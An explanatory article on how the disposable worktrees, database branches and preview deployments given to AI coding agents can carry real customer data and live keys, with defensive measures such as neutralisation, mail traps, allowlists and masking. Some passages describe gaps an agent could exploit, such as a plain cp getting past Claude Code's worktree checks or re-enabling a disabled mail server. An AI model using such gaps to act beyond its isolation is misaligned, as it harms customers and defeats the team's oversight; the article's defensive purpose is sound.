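# Real customer data and live credentials in the disposable copies given to AI agents

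## Disposable copies for AI agents and what comes along in them

An AI coding agent is a program in which a language model works on a software project largely on its own. It reads and edits files, runs commands and tests, checks the results, and continues until the task is done. Many teams let such an agent work in a disposable copy of the code, the data or the running application, made for one task and then deleted. The copy should keep the agent's mistakes away from production, the live system that serves real customers and holds their data.

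How well a disposable copy protects the original system depends on what was copied. A copy of a shop's database contains its customers' data, and a copy of its settings contains its credentials, which are the passwords, keys and tokens that prove to a service that a caller may act. A program with a live credential can charge a card or empty a production table, even if its own files are completely separate from the original's.

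Wickham Lamps, an online shop invented for this example, has 40,000 customers, a Postgres database, a payment provider and a mail service that sends order confirmations. One of its developers asks an agent to fix a checkout bug that sometimes causes a discount code to apply twice.

### Why agents get their own copies

Human teams have long tried out changes on staging, a standing test system that resembles production. A few developers can share one staging system if they tell each other what they are doing. Agents are easy to start by the dozen, and several working in one directory soon interfere with each other. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) describes one agent overwriting a file that another is editing, tests failing for reasons unrelated to the change under test, and agents not noticing that the code they are building on has changed. Git, which most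 teams use to keep the history of their code, doesn't solve this in its ordinary mode, because a directory can have only one branch (one line of development) open at a time.

Some evidence suggests that agents working together do better when each has its own workspace. Geng and Neubig (2026), in *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, divided large programming tasks among several agents, gave each its own working directory and merged the results after the agents had tested them. With the model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the score on PaperBench, where agents reproduce published research papers, rose from 57.2% for a single agent to 63.3%. On Commit0-Lite, where they write Python libraries from scratch, it rose from 53.1% to 59.1%. The multi-agent setup also changed planning and delegation, so the gains can't be attributed to separate directories alone. The cost roughly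 doubled on PaperBench and quadrupled on Commit0-Lite.

Databases raise the same problem because agents write to them by trial and error. Agents fork a database into several variants, compare the outcomes, discard most of the variants and merge the best one back, which *BranchBench* (2026) calls speculative branching. On Neon, a hosting service for Postgres, agents created 20 times more branches than humans and performed 50 times more rollbacks, according to *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025). Databricks' *State of AI Agents* (2026) reports that agents created 97% of new Neon branches in October 2025, up from 0.1% two years earlier. Databricks owns Neon and took the figure from its own usage records. The figure doesn't measure how many of the branches held real customer data.

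### The worktree: code first, then the keys

A worktree is a second working directory of the same Git repository, with its own files and branch. Git has had the feature since 2015, though the programmer who writes Emacs Redux learned of it only through AI agents. According to Git's manual, a linked worktree shares everything with the original except a few files, such as the one that records which branch is open. *Git worktrees for parallel AI coding agents*, a February 2026 post by the hosting company Upsun, shows that the main checkout has a folder named .git, while the worktree has a one-line text file that points back to it. Five full clones of a 500 MB repository take up 2.5 GB, while five worktrees duplicate only the working files.

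Git fills the new directory with tracked files, the ones it records in the project's history. Developers deliberately keep some files out of that history, usually including the environment file. This file, normally named .env, holds an application's settings, passwords and keys, which don't belong in a repository that the whole company can read. A fresh worktree therefore lacks it. When the agent at Wickham Lamps starts the shop, the program finds no database address and stops.

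So developers copy the file in by hand, link to the original, or write a setup script that fetches the values from a password manager. Tools now automate this step. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the command `claude --worktree checkout-fix` creates a directory and a new branch with tracked files only. If the project contains a file named `.worktreeinclude`, Claude Code also copies in the files that match a pattern in that list and that Git ignores. Anthropic's example copies two environment files and a secrets configuration. The same rule applies to worktrees that a developer requests, to parallel sessions in the desktop app, and to the worktrees of subagents, the helper agents that take over part of a job.

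Conductor, another tool for running coding agents side by side, reads the same file. Conductor's *worktreeinclude* advises teams to commit the list to Git when every worktree needs the same files, since it contains patterns and no secret values. That is correct, but committing the list also turns one developer's convenience into a standing rule, and each later worktree receives whatever is in the environment file on that machine. Conductor adds that production secrets belong with the hosting provider, but it selects files by name and Git status, so it copies live keys along with harmless ones.

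At Wickham Lamps three lines of the .env file matter:

- `DATABASE_URL` gives the address and password of the production database.
- `MAIL_KEY` is the live key of the mail service.
- `PAYMENT_KEY` is a test key, with which no money moves.

After the copying, the agent's worktree holds the shop's code and all three values, but no customer records. Any program in it can still read 40,000 customer records over the network, or send messages to all of those customers in the shop's name.

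The worktree also stays tied to the main checkout in ways that a developer may not expect. Git commands run in the worktree write to the shared .git directory, and plugins installed for the project load in it too. Anthropic explains that if a developer answers "Yes, and don't ask again" when Claude Code asks permission to run a command, such as a deployment, Claude Code normally saves the approval in the main checkout's settings. The approval then applies in every other worktree of the repository and remains after the developer deletes the worktree where they gave it.

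Claude Code does enforce a boundary by refusing file edits in the main checkout, commands that run from there, commands that redirect Git there, and commands whose text leaves unclear where Git would act. None of these checks tracks which files a shell command writes, so a plain `cp` into the main checkout gets past them, and only the ordinary permission and sandbox settings apply to it. The checks also cover only files and Git, so they don't apply to a request to the mail service. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* notes more generally that worktrees isolate code but not the runtime, so parallel agents share ports, databases and external services until somebody separates those as well.

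The copy is also not always deleted on time. When Claude Code runs without a person at the keyboard, it shows no exit prompt and leaves the worktree in place, along with any keys copied into it. Upsun mentions a developer who found 15 forgotten worktrees.

### The database branch: every customer from the first second

Suppose the developer at Wickham Lamps notices the production address in the .env file and decides to give the agent its own database. Copying a large database in full can take hours, but creating a database branch takes seconds because the branch shares its parent's pages, the blocks in which a database stores rows on disk. The system writes a new page only when someone changes an old one, a method called copy-on-write.

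A small case shows the bookkeeping. Let the shop's customer table fill just four pages, A to D, with 50 customers on each.

| Event | Production reads | Branch reads | Pages in storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the branch exists | A, B, C, D | – | 4 |
| Developer creates the branch | A, B, C, D | A, B, C, D | 4 |
| Agent changes an email address on page B | A, B, C, D | A, B2, C, D | 5 |
| A real customer on page D moves house | A, B, C, D2 | A, B2, C, D | 6 |

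Creating the branch copies no data. Neon describes the step as recording a new pointer to the parent's state. When the agent edits a customer on page B, the system stores a changed version, B2, which only the branch can see. Production still reads the old B. Likewise, the new address on D2 never reaches the branch, which keeps the customer's record as it was when the developer created the branch.

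The size of a database doesn't affect how quickly it can be copied. *Instantly Copy TB-Size Datasets* (Jain and Clark, 2025) describes a demonstration in which any visitor can copy, alter and restore a 1,047 GB database in less than a minute.

A new branch adds no storage, but it contains all of the parent's data because its pointer covers every page of the parent. In the example, a query on the branch returns all 200 customers, both before the agent writes anything and after its change adds one page. A complete copy is also the default in Neon's *Branching*. The alternative is a schema-only branch, which copies the table definitions but leaves the tables empty. In Jain and Clark's example with a table of three users, the full branch returns the same three names and the schema-only branch returns no rows, so somebody then has to supply test data.

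A Neon branch also inherits the parent Postgres database's roles, which are the accounts programs use to log in, and by default it keeps their passwords. According to Neon's *Protected branches*, the service generates new passwords only if the customer has marked the parent as protected, which requires a paid plan. Otherwise, the password for the agent's branch also works on the production database, and the agent needs only the production address, which may well be in a nearby .env file.

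If the application uses Neon's login service, a branch also copies its login data. Neon's *Branching authentication* lists what is included: users with their hashed (scrambled) passwords, session records, signing keys, and the credentials the shop uses to offer sign-in through companies such as Google. Each branch has its own login address, a token from one branch is not valid in another, and an agent can't log in as a real customer unless it knows that customer's password. Neon recommends using such branches as sandboxes for agents "without touching real user data". This is true of changes, which don't affect the real accounts, but an agent that reads the copied accounts is still reading real user data.

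The Wickham Lamps branch holds 40,000 names and addresses, the complete order history, the hashed passwords, and database roles whose passwords also work in production. It also contains a queue of unsent emails and the access token for the shop's courier company, which the shop's programmers once stored in a settings table.

### The preview deployment: one variable, two systems

The agent finishes its fix, tests it against the branch and pushes the code to the shared repository. The hosting platform then builds a preview deployment, a running version of the application made from one proposed change, with its own address, so that colleagues can try the shop before the change goes live. On Vercel, a large host for web applications, this happens by default whenever somebody pushes to a non-production branch or opens a pull request (a proposal to merge a change), according to Vercel's *Environments*.

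The preview needs the same settings that the .env file supplied on the laptop. Platforms deliver them as environment variables, named values that a program reads while it runs and that developers keep outside the code. In Vercel's *Environment variables*, which the company last updated in September 2026, each variable applies to one or more environments: production, preview, and development, the name for work on a developer's own machine. A preview value reaches all previews unless somebody sets another value for a particular Git branch. Netlify, a competitor, also lets a variable take a different value in each setting. The command `vercel env pull` writes the development values into an environment file, and that is where the one at Wickham Lamps came from. The shop's variables look like this:

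| Variable | Production | Preview | Development |
|---|---|---|---|
| `DATABASE_URL` | production database | production database | production database |
| `MAIL_KEY` | live key | same live key | same live key |
| `PAYMENT_KEY` | live key | test key | test key |

Vercel tells its users that previews use the variables assigned to the preview environment, not production's. But a developer can assign the same variable to all three environments. If `DATABASE_URL` is assigned this way with the production address and password, every preview connects to the production database. The preview still has its own code and web address, but its order page reads and writes live orders instead of using the database branch where the agent tested its fix.

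The shop may not have chosen this deliberately. Prisma sells a Postgres service that customers can add to a Vercel project. According to Prisma's *Vercel*, the integration connects one database to production, preview and development by default, so previews use production's data. The command that installs it also downloads the development variables to the developer's laptop unless the developer opts out. Neon's *Connecting with the Vercel-Managed Integration* describes slightly narrower defaults, with only production and preview preselected. Neon recommends a separate database branch for each preview, but the developer has to switch that option on. With Neon's other Vercel integration, each preview gets its own branch, so two shops that both use Vercel and Neon can have quite different previews.

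The difference matters most when a build changes the database. Neon suggests adding migrations (scripts that alter the structure of tables) to the build command so that each preview's database matches the new code. That is good advice when each preview has its own branch, but if previews and production share one `DATABASE_URL`, the build would alter production's tables before anyone had reviewed the agent's change.

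Separating previews from the production database afterwards takes some care. Vercel applies a changed variable only to new deployments, so older previews stay connected to production. Prisma also warns about leftover settings, such as a second connection variable that a developer added by hand and that still points to the live database. The first deployment of a new Vercel project is always a production deployment with production variables, even when a person or an agent explicitly asks for a preview.

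Vercel now offers a team policy, described in *Environment variables now use Config and Secret types*, that requires a secret's production value to differ from its value everywhere else. The policy would have caught `MAIL_KEY` at Wickham Lamps if the team had marked it as a secret and turned the policy on. But it compares values, so two different passwords to the same production database would pass. Marking a variable as a secret also hides its value from team members after they save it, but deployments still receive the value, so an agent that writes the preview's code can write code that reads it.

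The preview of the checkout fix holds the agent's code, the production database password and the live mail key, but no customer records of its own. New Vercel projects require visitors to log in, so the shop adds another credential, a bypass secret that lets its agent test the page. Vercel keeps preview deployments for six months by default, and a preview's Neon branch lasts as long.

### Data, keys and reach

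It is useful to consider separately what data a copy contains, which keys it contains, and what it can reach, because these can vary independently. The shop's worktree contained no customer data, but it did contain a key that gave access to every customer's record. A branch with false names in place of the real ones could still contain the courier's token, and a copy with an empty test database can also contain a live mail key. What a copy can reach depends partly on a credential's scope, the set of resources and actions that it permits, and partly on the copy's outgoing connections, the routes by which it can act on or send data to anything outside it. A powerful key is of little use on a machine with no outgoing connections, while a machine with open network access may be able to reach internal services that require no key.

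One approach is to keep real customer data in the copy, because many bugs show up only in real records, and to disable the copy's mail servers, scheduled jobs, payment keys and similar links, which is called neutralisation. Another is masking, which replaces real values with false or altered ones before the agent sees them. Masking protects customers to the extent that nobody can work out who they were. The strictest approach is to give agents invented records and no customer data.

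Opinions on credentials are similarly divided. Some teams give the copy harmless developer keys, such as the shop's test key for payments, so that the application starts and a mistake does little harm. Others issue short-lived credentials, which expire within minutes or hours and can have a narrow scope. Still others keep credentials out of the copy and send its requests through a credential proxy, a service outside the copy that adds the key to approved requests so that the agent never holds it.

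## Keeping real data and switching off the copy's outgoing connections

The discount bug at Wickham Lamps affects only some orders, and nobody knows yet what those orders have in common. The cause might be a customer with two accounts, or an order from before the shop changed its tax settings. The real database contains all of these unusual cases, including those a developer wouldn't think to put in made-up test records. Many teams therefore keep the real records in the copy and switch off its outgoing connections.

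### Why teams want real records

GOV.UK, the British government's website, copies its production data every night to a test system called staging. Every Monday it also copies the data to integration, a second test system that content designers use for training. According to *Environment data sync*, a page in GOV.UK's developer documentation, real data makes changes easier to test, and the copying also automatically tests disaster recovery. A scheduled job for each application backs up the production database to online storage. The storage service replicates the backup to the test systems, where another job restores it over the old data. A broken backup can therefore show up as a failed restore before anyone needs it in an emergency.

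Such a copy helped GitLab, which hosts code for other companies, recover from an outage. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes how an engineer copied the production database to staging to make a load test more accurate. About six hours later, during a repair, an engineer mistakenly deleted some 300 GB of production data. GitLab then discovered that it had no regular backups. The backup program had been failing because it was too old for the database, and the mail system had rejected the warning emails. GitLab rebuilt the site from the staging copy because the only other usable copy was almost 24 hours old.

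GitLab's copying procedure deletes all webhooks, the automatic requests an application sends to other systems when something happens, so that staging can't trigger them by accident. This added work to the rescue, because the engineers had to recover production's webhooks from a second copy of the same snapshot.

The recovery argument is weaker for an agent's disposable copy. A Neon branch points to pages that production already uses, so creating one doesn't test a backup. The arguments about odd records and volume do apply. In *Breach Case 4*, an article for New Zealand's privacy regulator, Sanson (2017) advises testers to use fake or altered data but concedes that real data is readily available, varied and plentiful.

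GOV.UK sanitises some applications' data in its integration environment but not in staging. Only people with access to production can use staging, so they could see the same records anyway. That is a good argument for staff access, but when an agent runs on a hosted model, another company receives whatever the agent reads.

### The outgoing connections, one by one

Two software companies have published detailed guides to these connections. Shift64's *The Staging Paradox* (2026) covers WooCommerce, a program for running an online shop on WordPress. Apengu's *Copying Production Odoo to Staging Without Emailing Your Customers* (2026) goes through the source code of Odoo, which companies use for sales, stock, invoices and payroll. Shift64 sells safe copies as part of its service, and so does Apengu's hosting company, Skysize, but both guides include code that readers can check.

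An application usually sends email by logging in to a mail server with an address and password from its settings or a database table. Disabling the stored entry for that server may not be enough, because the application can fall back on another server specified at start-up. Odoo prevents this by adding an active dummy server that points to a nonexistent host, so every attempt to send email fails with an error.

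*Archiving Mail Servers*, from Coopdevs, warns that a copy that logs in to the company's mailbox may also collect incoming messages, which production then never receives. At Wickham Lamps, a customer's complaint could arrive in an agent's branch and disappear when the developer deletes the branch. Odoo 18 turns this collection off as well, as shown by its own instructions for disconnecting mail, which the Linux distribution Debian republishes in *neutralize.sql*.

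Applications usually send text messages through web requests to a messaging company, so disabling the mail servers doesn't stop them. A team has to remove that company's key from the copy or replace it with a dummy. Odoo does this for WhatsApp. For push notifications, it deletes the authorisation keys, the list of customers' devices and any messages waiting to be sent.

Scheduled jobs run automatically at set times. In a shop they send reminders, renew subscriptions and issue invoices, and they can start doing so in a copy soon after somebody starts the application there. Odoo deactivates all of them except one that tidies the database. A developer who needs to test a job can still run it by hand, according to an answer on Odoo's forum, *database neutralize option in odoo16*.

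Queued work is work that production has put off until later, such as the unsent emails in the Wickham Lamps branch. If the copy's application processes that queue, it sends those emails as well as production, and customers get each one twice. Shift64 warns that deactivating a WordPress plugin doesn't empty its queue. Somebody has to delete the waiting tasks, preferably before the application first starts.

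Testing itself can set off webhooks. A shop that sends each paid order to a warehouse, for example, will also send an order that an agent places to test the checkout. Odoo replaces each webhook's address with text that leads nowhere, which keeps the webhook's other settings available for inspection. GitLab deletes the webhooks, which is simpler but loses those settings.

A copy with a live payment key can charge real cards, and a subscription plugin may do so on schedule without a customer present. Replacing the live key with a test key, like the one in the shop's `.env` file, prevents this and still lets an agent try the whole purchase. Many plugins have a "test mode" checkbox, but Shift64 points out that its setting is in the database, so each fresh copy from production turns live payments back on, and the key has to be replaced after every copy.

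A copy may also connect to the live shop's search index, because many shops keep the index in a separate service and update it whenever a product changes. If the copy has the address and key of production's index, an agent that deletes a few lamps as a test can remove them from the live shop's search results. Giving the copy its own index prevents this, and GOV.UK has a separate job that copies search data. Public search engines can also find a copy and list its pages. Debian's *neutralize.sql* for Odoo's website module removes the live domain names and adds an instruction asking search engines not to visit the copy.

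Access tokens in database rows are easy to overlook because they don't appear in any environment file. When an employee connects a calendar, the application stores a token in that employee's record, so every database branch includes it. Debian's *neutralize.sql* for the Microsoft calendar module blanks the access token and the refresh token, which the application uses to obtain new access tokens. According to Apengu, other Odoo files replace tokens and keys for Facebook, UPS and Amazon, as well as the number a Belgian employer uses to submit staff declarations. An older Odoo manual also advises giving a duplicate database a new identifier, because two databases with the same one could cause invoicing problems with Odoo's own servers.

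### Odoo's neutralisation, module by module

Odoo consists of modules, each of which adds a function such as invoicing or delivery. The neutralisation command looks in each installed module for a file named `data/neutralize.sql`. Odoo runs the database commands in each file it finds and skips any module without one, giving no warning and making no log entry. Apengu counts 76 such files in Odoo's Community edition, with more in the Enterprise edition.

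Suppose Wickham Lamps ran on Odoo with five modules, including a courier module that its own programmer wrote:

| Module | Has the file? | The copy after neutralisation |
|---|---|---|
| `base` | yes | Mail servers are off, only one scheduled job is active, and webhooks lead nowhere |
| `delivery_ups_rest` | yes | The UPS credentials are the word "dummy" |
| `sale_amazon` | yes | The seller key and refresh token are useless |
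| `base_automation` | no | Custom code still runs when somebody changes a record |
| the shop's courier module | no | The courier's address and token still work |

An agent now marks a test order as paid in this copy. The change triggers custom code that calls the courier company with the live token, and the courier arranges a collection. Yet Odoo has logged "Neutralization finished" and shows a banner marking the database as neutralised. Turning off the scheduled jobs stopped automations that run at set times, but not those that run when somebody creates or edits a record, which an agent does constantly to test its changes.

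Odoo doesn't always neutralise a copy by itself. Odoo's *Command-line interface (CLI)* lists `--neutralize` as an option for the commands that load or duplicate a database. Odoo's *Neutralized database*, however, describes any testing database as neutralised, including duplicates and the staging databases on Odoo.sh, the company's hosting service. A company that runs Odoo on its own server should go by the CLI page. An ordinary Postgres restore doesn't involve Odoo, so it doesn't switch off any connections, and neither would creating a Neon branch. The developer or a script has to run `odoo neutralize` on the branch before starting the application.

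If the commands in one module's file fail, the whole run stops and Odoo reports that the database is not neutralised. But a set-up script that ignores the error would still start the copy with its outgoing connections on.

Neutralisation can also leave a credential behind. For mail servers, Odoo's commands change only the setting that makes a server active, so a password stored in the same row remains. An agent investigating why order confirmations aren't arriving could find the inactive server and turn it back on. Apengu recommends overwriting the credential as well, since developers turn connections back on when they want to test something. Even then, the original key remains valid, because database commands can't revoke it at the company that issued it.

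For a shop's own modules, Apengu suggests writing the missing neutralisation file. It should point the connection to an invalid address, overwrite the key, empty the queue and replace any custom code that contacts other companies' systems. Odoo will then run the file whenever it neutralises a copy. The command `odoo neutralize --stdout` prints what Odoo would run, so a developer can compare the modules in the output with those installed. Apengu's full manual check takes about ten minutes per copy. That may be reasonable for one staging system but not for dozens of branches a day, so a team that gives copies to agents would need to automate most of it.

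### Mail traps and permitted destinations

Neutralisation works only for connections that somebody has thought of. A mail trap depends less on that foresight, because it catches outgoing messages from any part of the application. It delivers them to a single mailbox or a local page where developers can read them. An agent can then check that an order confirmation shows the right discount, which it couldn't do if the mail server were off.

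Shift64's trap for WordPress redirects messages to one fixed address, puts the original recipient in the subject line and removes anyone copied in. It catches only messages that pass through WordPress's own mail function, so it misses those from plugins that use the underlying mail library directly, keep their own connection to a mail server, or send through companies such as Mailgun or SendGrid with a web request. Shift64 advises sending a test message from every plugin to check whether the trap catches it.

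The trap has another weakness, visible in its code. It works only if the WordPress setting `WP_ENVIRONMENT_TYPE` is set to a value other than "production". If a developer copies the live shop's settings unchanged, the trap stays off and customers get the mail. Shift64 calls this setting "a hint, not a guarantee" elsewhere in the same guide.

A list of permitted destinations covers more than mail, because the machine or container running the copy blocks every network connection to an address not on the list. At Wickham Lamps, the list might include the database branch, the payment company, the shared code repository, the site where the build downloads software libraries, and the model's provider. A request to the courier company would fail, even if everybody had forgotten about the token in the settings table. Text messages and old webhooks would fail too, unless their destinations were on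 the list for some other reason.

The restriction has to cover the whole copy. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, Claude Code's tool for fetching web pages checks each site's name against a blocklist, and a team can add rules about which sites the tool may visit. Neither the blocklist nor the rules apply to web requests from the shop's own code, which don't go through that tool. When Claude Code runs in Anthropic's cloud, all outbound traffic passes through a proxy, which helps with logging and abuse prevention. A log can show where a request went only after it was sent, so a team has to block any requests it wants to prevent.

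A permitted destination can still receive data it shouldn't have. The agent needs access to the code repository to deliver its fix, and it could push a test file there that contains 200 real customers' records. The payment company may accept test and live payments at the same address, and whether money moves then depends on the key. If the team permits the mail service so the agent can test sending, an agent with a live mail key could email all 40,000 customers. A list of permitted destinations therefore works best with harmless keys.

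### When somebody misses a connection

Shift64 describes a developer who cloned a WooCommerce shop's database, checked that the home page loaded and started work. Within 24 hours, the copy's scheduled job had sent about 800 abandoned-cart emails with discount codes to customers who had already bought what was in their carts. A webhook passed a test order to the fulfilment centre, which shipped it to a real address. The copy also reported test purchases to the shop's analytics service, which distorted the shop's advertising figures for weeks. Shift64 doesn't name the shop and presents the story as a typical case, so it is better evidence of how such accidents happen than of how often they happen.

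Practitioners' accounts suggest that mass mailings from copies are common. In *The HBO Max Integration Test Email Means You Should Make Automation Safer*, Little recalls working at a company where someone restored the production database to a development system and accidentally emailed all the customers. When Little asks about this at database events, many people raise their hands. Little wrote this after HBO Max sent a message titled "Integration Test Email #1" to millions of people in June 2021. Little thinks a copy of production data was the most likely cause but says an automated deployment could also have caused it.

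SQLServerCentral's *The Test Mistake* describes how its writer mistakenly sent thousands of emails from a copy of a production database. Few customers complained, because the copy held their real account data and the message looked like an ordinary extra one. Realistic data can therefore make this kind of mistake harder for outsiders to notice.

These accounts all involve people rather than agents, and none measures how often a copy emails customers. An agent can go wrong in the same ways, because the jobs, queues and webhooks run the same whether a person or an agent started the application. Teams also create many more copies for agents than they used to for developers, and each new copy is another chance to skip a step.

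### What disconnecting the copy leaves exposed

Switching off a copy's outgoing connections does not keep intruders out. Kiddicare, a British retailer of pushchairs and car seats, loaded real customer data onto a test site in November 2015. The company later notified 794,000 people that a breach might have affected them, according to IBTimes UK's *Kiddicare hack*. In *Kiddicare customers at risk after data spills from test server*, Cluley reported in May 2016 that hackers had obtained names, delivery addresses, telephone numbers and email addresses, but no payment details. Sanson's article, dated June 2017, puts the company's admission a year too late.

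Kiddicare learned of the breach from customers who received suspicious messages asking them to fill in a survey. Sanson writes that a security company traced the customers' phone numbers to the dataset on the test site. Nobody could say exactly when the attackers had taken it. A mail trap or a list of blocked webhooks on the test site would not have helped, because the attackers sent the messages themselves.

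Sanson also describes two near misses in New Zealand where software developers took clients' real data to their own offices. Hackers broke into one developer's system. The other developer forgot to remove the data before uploading the finished software to a public website. An agent could make the same mistake as the second developer by saving customer records in the project folder and including them in its proposed change.

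Neutralisation leaves names, addresses, salaries and bank details in an Odoo database unchanged, along with attached files, which may include signed contracts and identity documents. Apengu says staging needs the same protection as production but often has a shared login and an address that somebody once pasted into a chat. GitLab restricted direct access to its staging database much as it did for production. Deleting a disposable copy promptly also gives intruders less time to find it. A preview deployment left online for six months is exposed for about as long as Kiddicare's test site was.

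### The connection to the model's provider

If an agent's model runs on another company's servers, developers can't cut the connection to those servers without stopping the agent. The model chooses each next step from the results of the agent's commands and queries, so those results have to be sent to it. When the agent at Wickham Lamps looks up 50 orders with discount codes, the names and addresses in those orders leave the copy, even if every mail server and webhook is off. A team can limit what the agent reads, mask the email columns first, or use a model that runs on the team's own machines.

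The provider may also keep what it receives. The following periods come from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's *Abuse monitoring* and Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*, and applied in late 2026:

| Service | Usual retention of prompts and answers |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, business accounts | 30 days |
| Claude Code, personal accounts | 30 days, or 5 years if the user lets Anthropic train models on the data |
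| OpenAI's programming interface | up to 30 days in monitoring logs; some features keep data until the customer deletes it |
| Google's Gemini programming interface | 55 days |
| Claude Fable or GPT Astra through Google Cloud | up to 30 days |

Each company allows exceptions. Anthropic's *API and data retention* adds that the company may keep a session for up to two years if its automated safety systems flag it. OpenAI can keep logs longer if the law requires it or if the company needs them to protect its services or other people from harm.

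Some business customers have zero data retention agreements, under which the provider doesn't store prompts or answers after responding. Anthropic has restricted this option for its strongest models. Under Anthropic's *Covered Models*, Claude Fable 5 and its successors, including Fable 5.2 of November 2026, normally require at least 30 days of retention on every platform. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some misuse shows up only across many requests, for example when someone tries hundreds of variations of a forbidden prompt. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. If the safety systems flag one, a small group of approved reviewers may open it, and Anthropic logs each access.

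Anthropic and OpenAI are introducing alternatives. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it began phasing in during fall 2026, can keep the monitoring data in cloud storage that the customer controls. During the phase-in, some eligible customers can get a temporary exemption from the 30-day rule. OpenAI was testing a system called Private Safety Processing in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). The system looks for patterns of misuse across related requests while keeping the zero-retention protections. OpenAI's documentation now offers it to approved customers who provide their own storage. Under any of these arrangements, the provider still processes the customer records that the agent sends, even if it stores none.

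Claude Code also saves transcripts of its sessions on the developer's laptop as plain text, for 30 days by default, so that the developer can resume earlier work. The transcripts are in a separate folder, so deleting the worktree or the database branch doesn't delete them. If the agent at Wickham Lamps printed 50 customer records during its search, those records can stay on the laptop for a month after the branch is gone. The developer can shorten that period with the `cleanupPeriodDays` setting. Sending Anthropic a comment with the `/feedback` command uploads the full conversation, which Anthropic keeps for five years.

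## Masking customer data before the agent sees it

An agent that uses a hosted model sends the customer records it reads to the model's provider, even when it works in a neutralised copy. Masking replaces the names, email addresses and phone numbers in those records with false or altered ones. Somebody might still recognise a customer from a combination of unmasked facts, such as a postcode and a purchase date.

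### What masking preserves

The usual alternative to real data is seed data, a small set of invented records for testing. Besides missing unusual cases, seed data rarely matches the scale of a production database, according to Neon, which sells masked branches. A search that is instant with 200 invented customers may time out with 40,000 real ones. Somebody also has to update the seed data whenever the tables change. An engineer at Neo.Tax, quoted by Neon, said staff used to copy values from the database into test files by hand, which took several days for every change.

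Many teams have copied their production database and run their own clean-up script on the copy. Good masking keeps the links between tables, but Neon points out that these scripts often break them by altering each column separately. An order may then belong to a customer number that no longer exists.

For the discount bug at Wickham Lamps, the agent may not need real customer details as long as the links are intact. If the bug affects orders from before the shop changed its tax settings, the agent needs the dates, amounts and discount codes, not the customers' names. But some bugs depend on the values that masking replaces. Suppose the shop treats `Nora@whitlock.example` and `nora@whitlock.example` as two customers and gives each a discount. If masking replaces both addresses with random ones, the agent can no longer see that they differed only in capitalization.

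### Masked rows and masked queries

Static masking rewrites the stored values once. Dynamic masking leaves the real values in the database and changes what certain users see when they query it. PostgreSQL Anonymizer, a free extension for Postgres developed mainly by the French company Dalibo, can do both.

PostgreSQL Anonymizer's tutorial *2- Dynamic Masking* describes a shop owner with two employees, Jack and Pierre. The owner has marked Pierre's database role as masked, so when both employees run the same query on the suppliers table, Jack sees the contact name "Johnny Ryall" and Pierre sees "CONFIDENTIAL". Dynamic masking suits an analyst like Pierre, who only reads data.

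A coding agent usually needs to do more. PostgreSQL Anonymizer's *Security* lists what each kind of role may do, including the following:

| Action | Owner of the database | Masked role |
|---|---|---|
| Read the masked data | yes | yes |
| Read the real data | yes | no |
| Add, change or delete rows | yes | no |
| Create tables | yes | no |
| Set masking rules | yes | no |

To test a checkout fix, the agent has to place orders and may have to run a migration that creates a table. It therefore needs the owner's rights, which let it read the real data. A masked role also can't use `EXPLAIN`, which shows how Postgres will carry out a query and helps developers work out why a page is slow. Only static masking works for an agent with full rights, because it overwrites the real values before the agent gets the copy.

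Security flaws are another reason to prefer static masking. Dalibo's *PostgreSQL Anonymizer 3.2* (2026) announced fixes for three critical vulnerabilities that, under certain circumstances, let a user gain superuser rights, which give unrestricted control of the database. With dynamic masking, a user who exploited such a flaw could read every real value. Dalibo urged everyone to upgrade.

Other dynamic tools have a similar limit. Bytebase, which makes database access software, masks query results in its own SQL editor. According to its *Postgres dynamic data masking*, direct connections to Postgres bypass this masking, and an agent normally connects directly, using the address and password in its environment file. Bytebase recommends PostgreSQL Anonymizer for refreshing test databases.

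Static masking takes time and storage because Postgres has to rewrite every row of every table with a masked column. In the earlier example of 200 customers on four pages, creating a branch added no pages. Masking the email column changes all 200 rows, so the branch needs its own version of each page, and storage grows from four pages to at least eight. Neon charges for the extra storage. When it introduced the feature, Neon said it was working on a dynamic version to avoid that cost. With dynamic masking, the real values would remain in the branch, so its safety would depend on which role the agent received.

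### Five ways to change a value

A team chooses a technique for each column. The table applies the main ones to data from the lamp shop:

| Technique | Real data | Masked data |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Nora Whitlock | Carla Munoz |
| Shuffling | order 5001 belongs to customer 101 | order 5001 belongs to customer 103 |
| Added noise | order total of 80.00 | order total of 85.20 |
| Generalisation | born on 14 May 1986 | born between 1980 and 1990 |
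| Consistent pseudonym | the same phone number in two tables | the same code in both tables |

Substitution can be as simple as writing "CONFIDENTIAL" in every row. PostgreSQL Anonymizer's *Various Masking Strategies* calls destroying data this way the fastest and safest method, but the result is poorly suited to testing a page that sorts customers by name. The extension can also generate plausible names, addresses and bank account numbers. Its older functions, prefixed `fake_`, draw from only 1,000 English values per category by default. More than 70 newer ones, prefixed `dummy_`, also cover languages such as French, Japanese and Arabic. Partial scrambling keeps some real characters, for example the first and last two digits of a card number.

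Shuffling moves real values around within a column. One of the extension's tutorials shuffles the customer numbers in a table of payments so that nobody can identify the shop's best customer. Every payment still belongs to an existing customer, but usually to the wrong one. Shuffling would be a bad choice for the discount bug, because an agent looking for customers who used a code twice would find repeat uses that the shuffling had created.

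Adding noise randomly shifts numbers and dates within a limit, such as 10% either way. Averages stay roughly right, but a noisy order total no longer equals the sum of the items in the order. An agent could easily mistake that for a bug and try to fix it. Noise also protects data less well under dynamic masking, which applies a new random shift to each query, because a user can request the same value many times and average the results to estimate the original. Static masking prevents this by applying the noise only once.

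For answers chosen from a short list, the extension can add noise with a mathematical privacy guarantee called local differential privacy. It either keeps an answer or replaces it at random with one of the other options. In the standard form, the chance of keeping the true answer is e^ε / (e^ε + k − 1), where k is the number of possible answers and ε sets the strength of the protection. For a product rating from one to five stars with ε = 1, the true rating is kept about 40% of the time, and each of the other four replaces it about 15% of the time. A single rating then reveals little about the customer, but the shop can still estimate the overall distribution from thousands of ratings.

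Generalisation replaces an exact value with a range. This keeps the data true but changes its type, so an application that expects a date of birth can't work with "1980 to 1990". The PostgreSQL Anonymizer documentation therefore recommends its range functions for separate views of the data, such as views for statistics. In an agent's copy, a team could set each date of birth to 1 January of the real year, so the column still contains dates.

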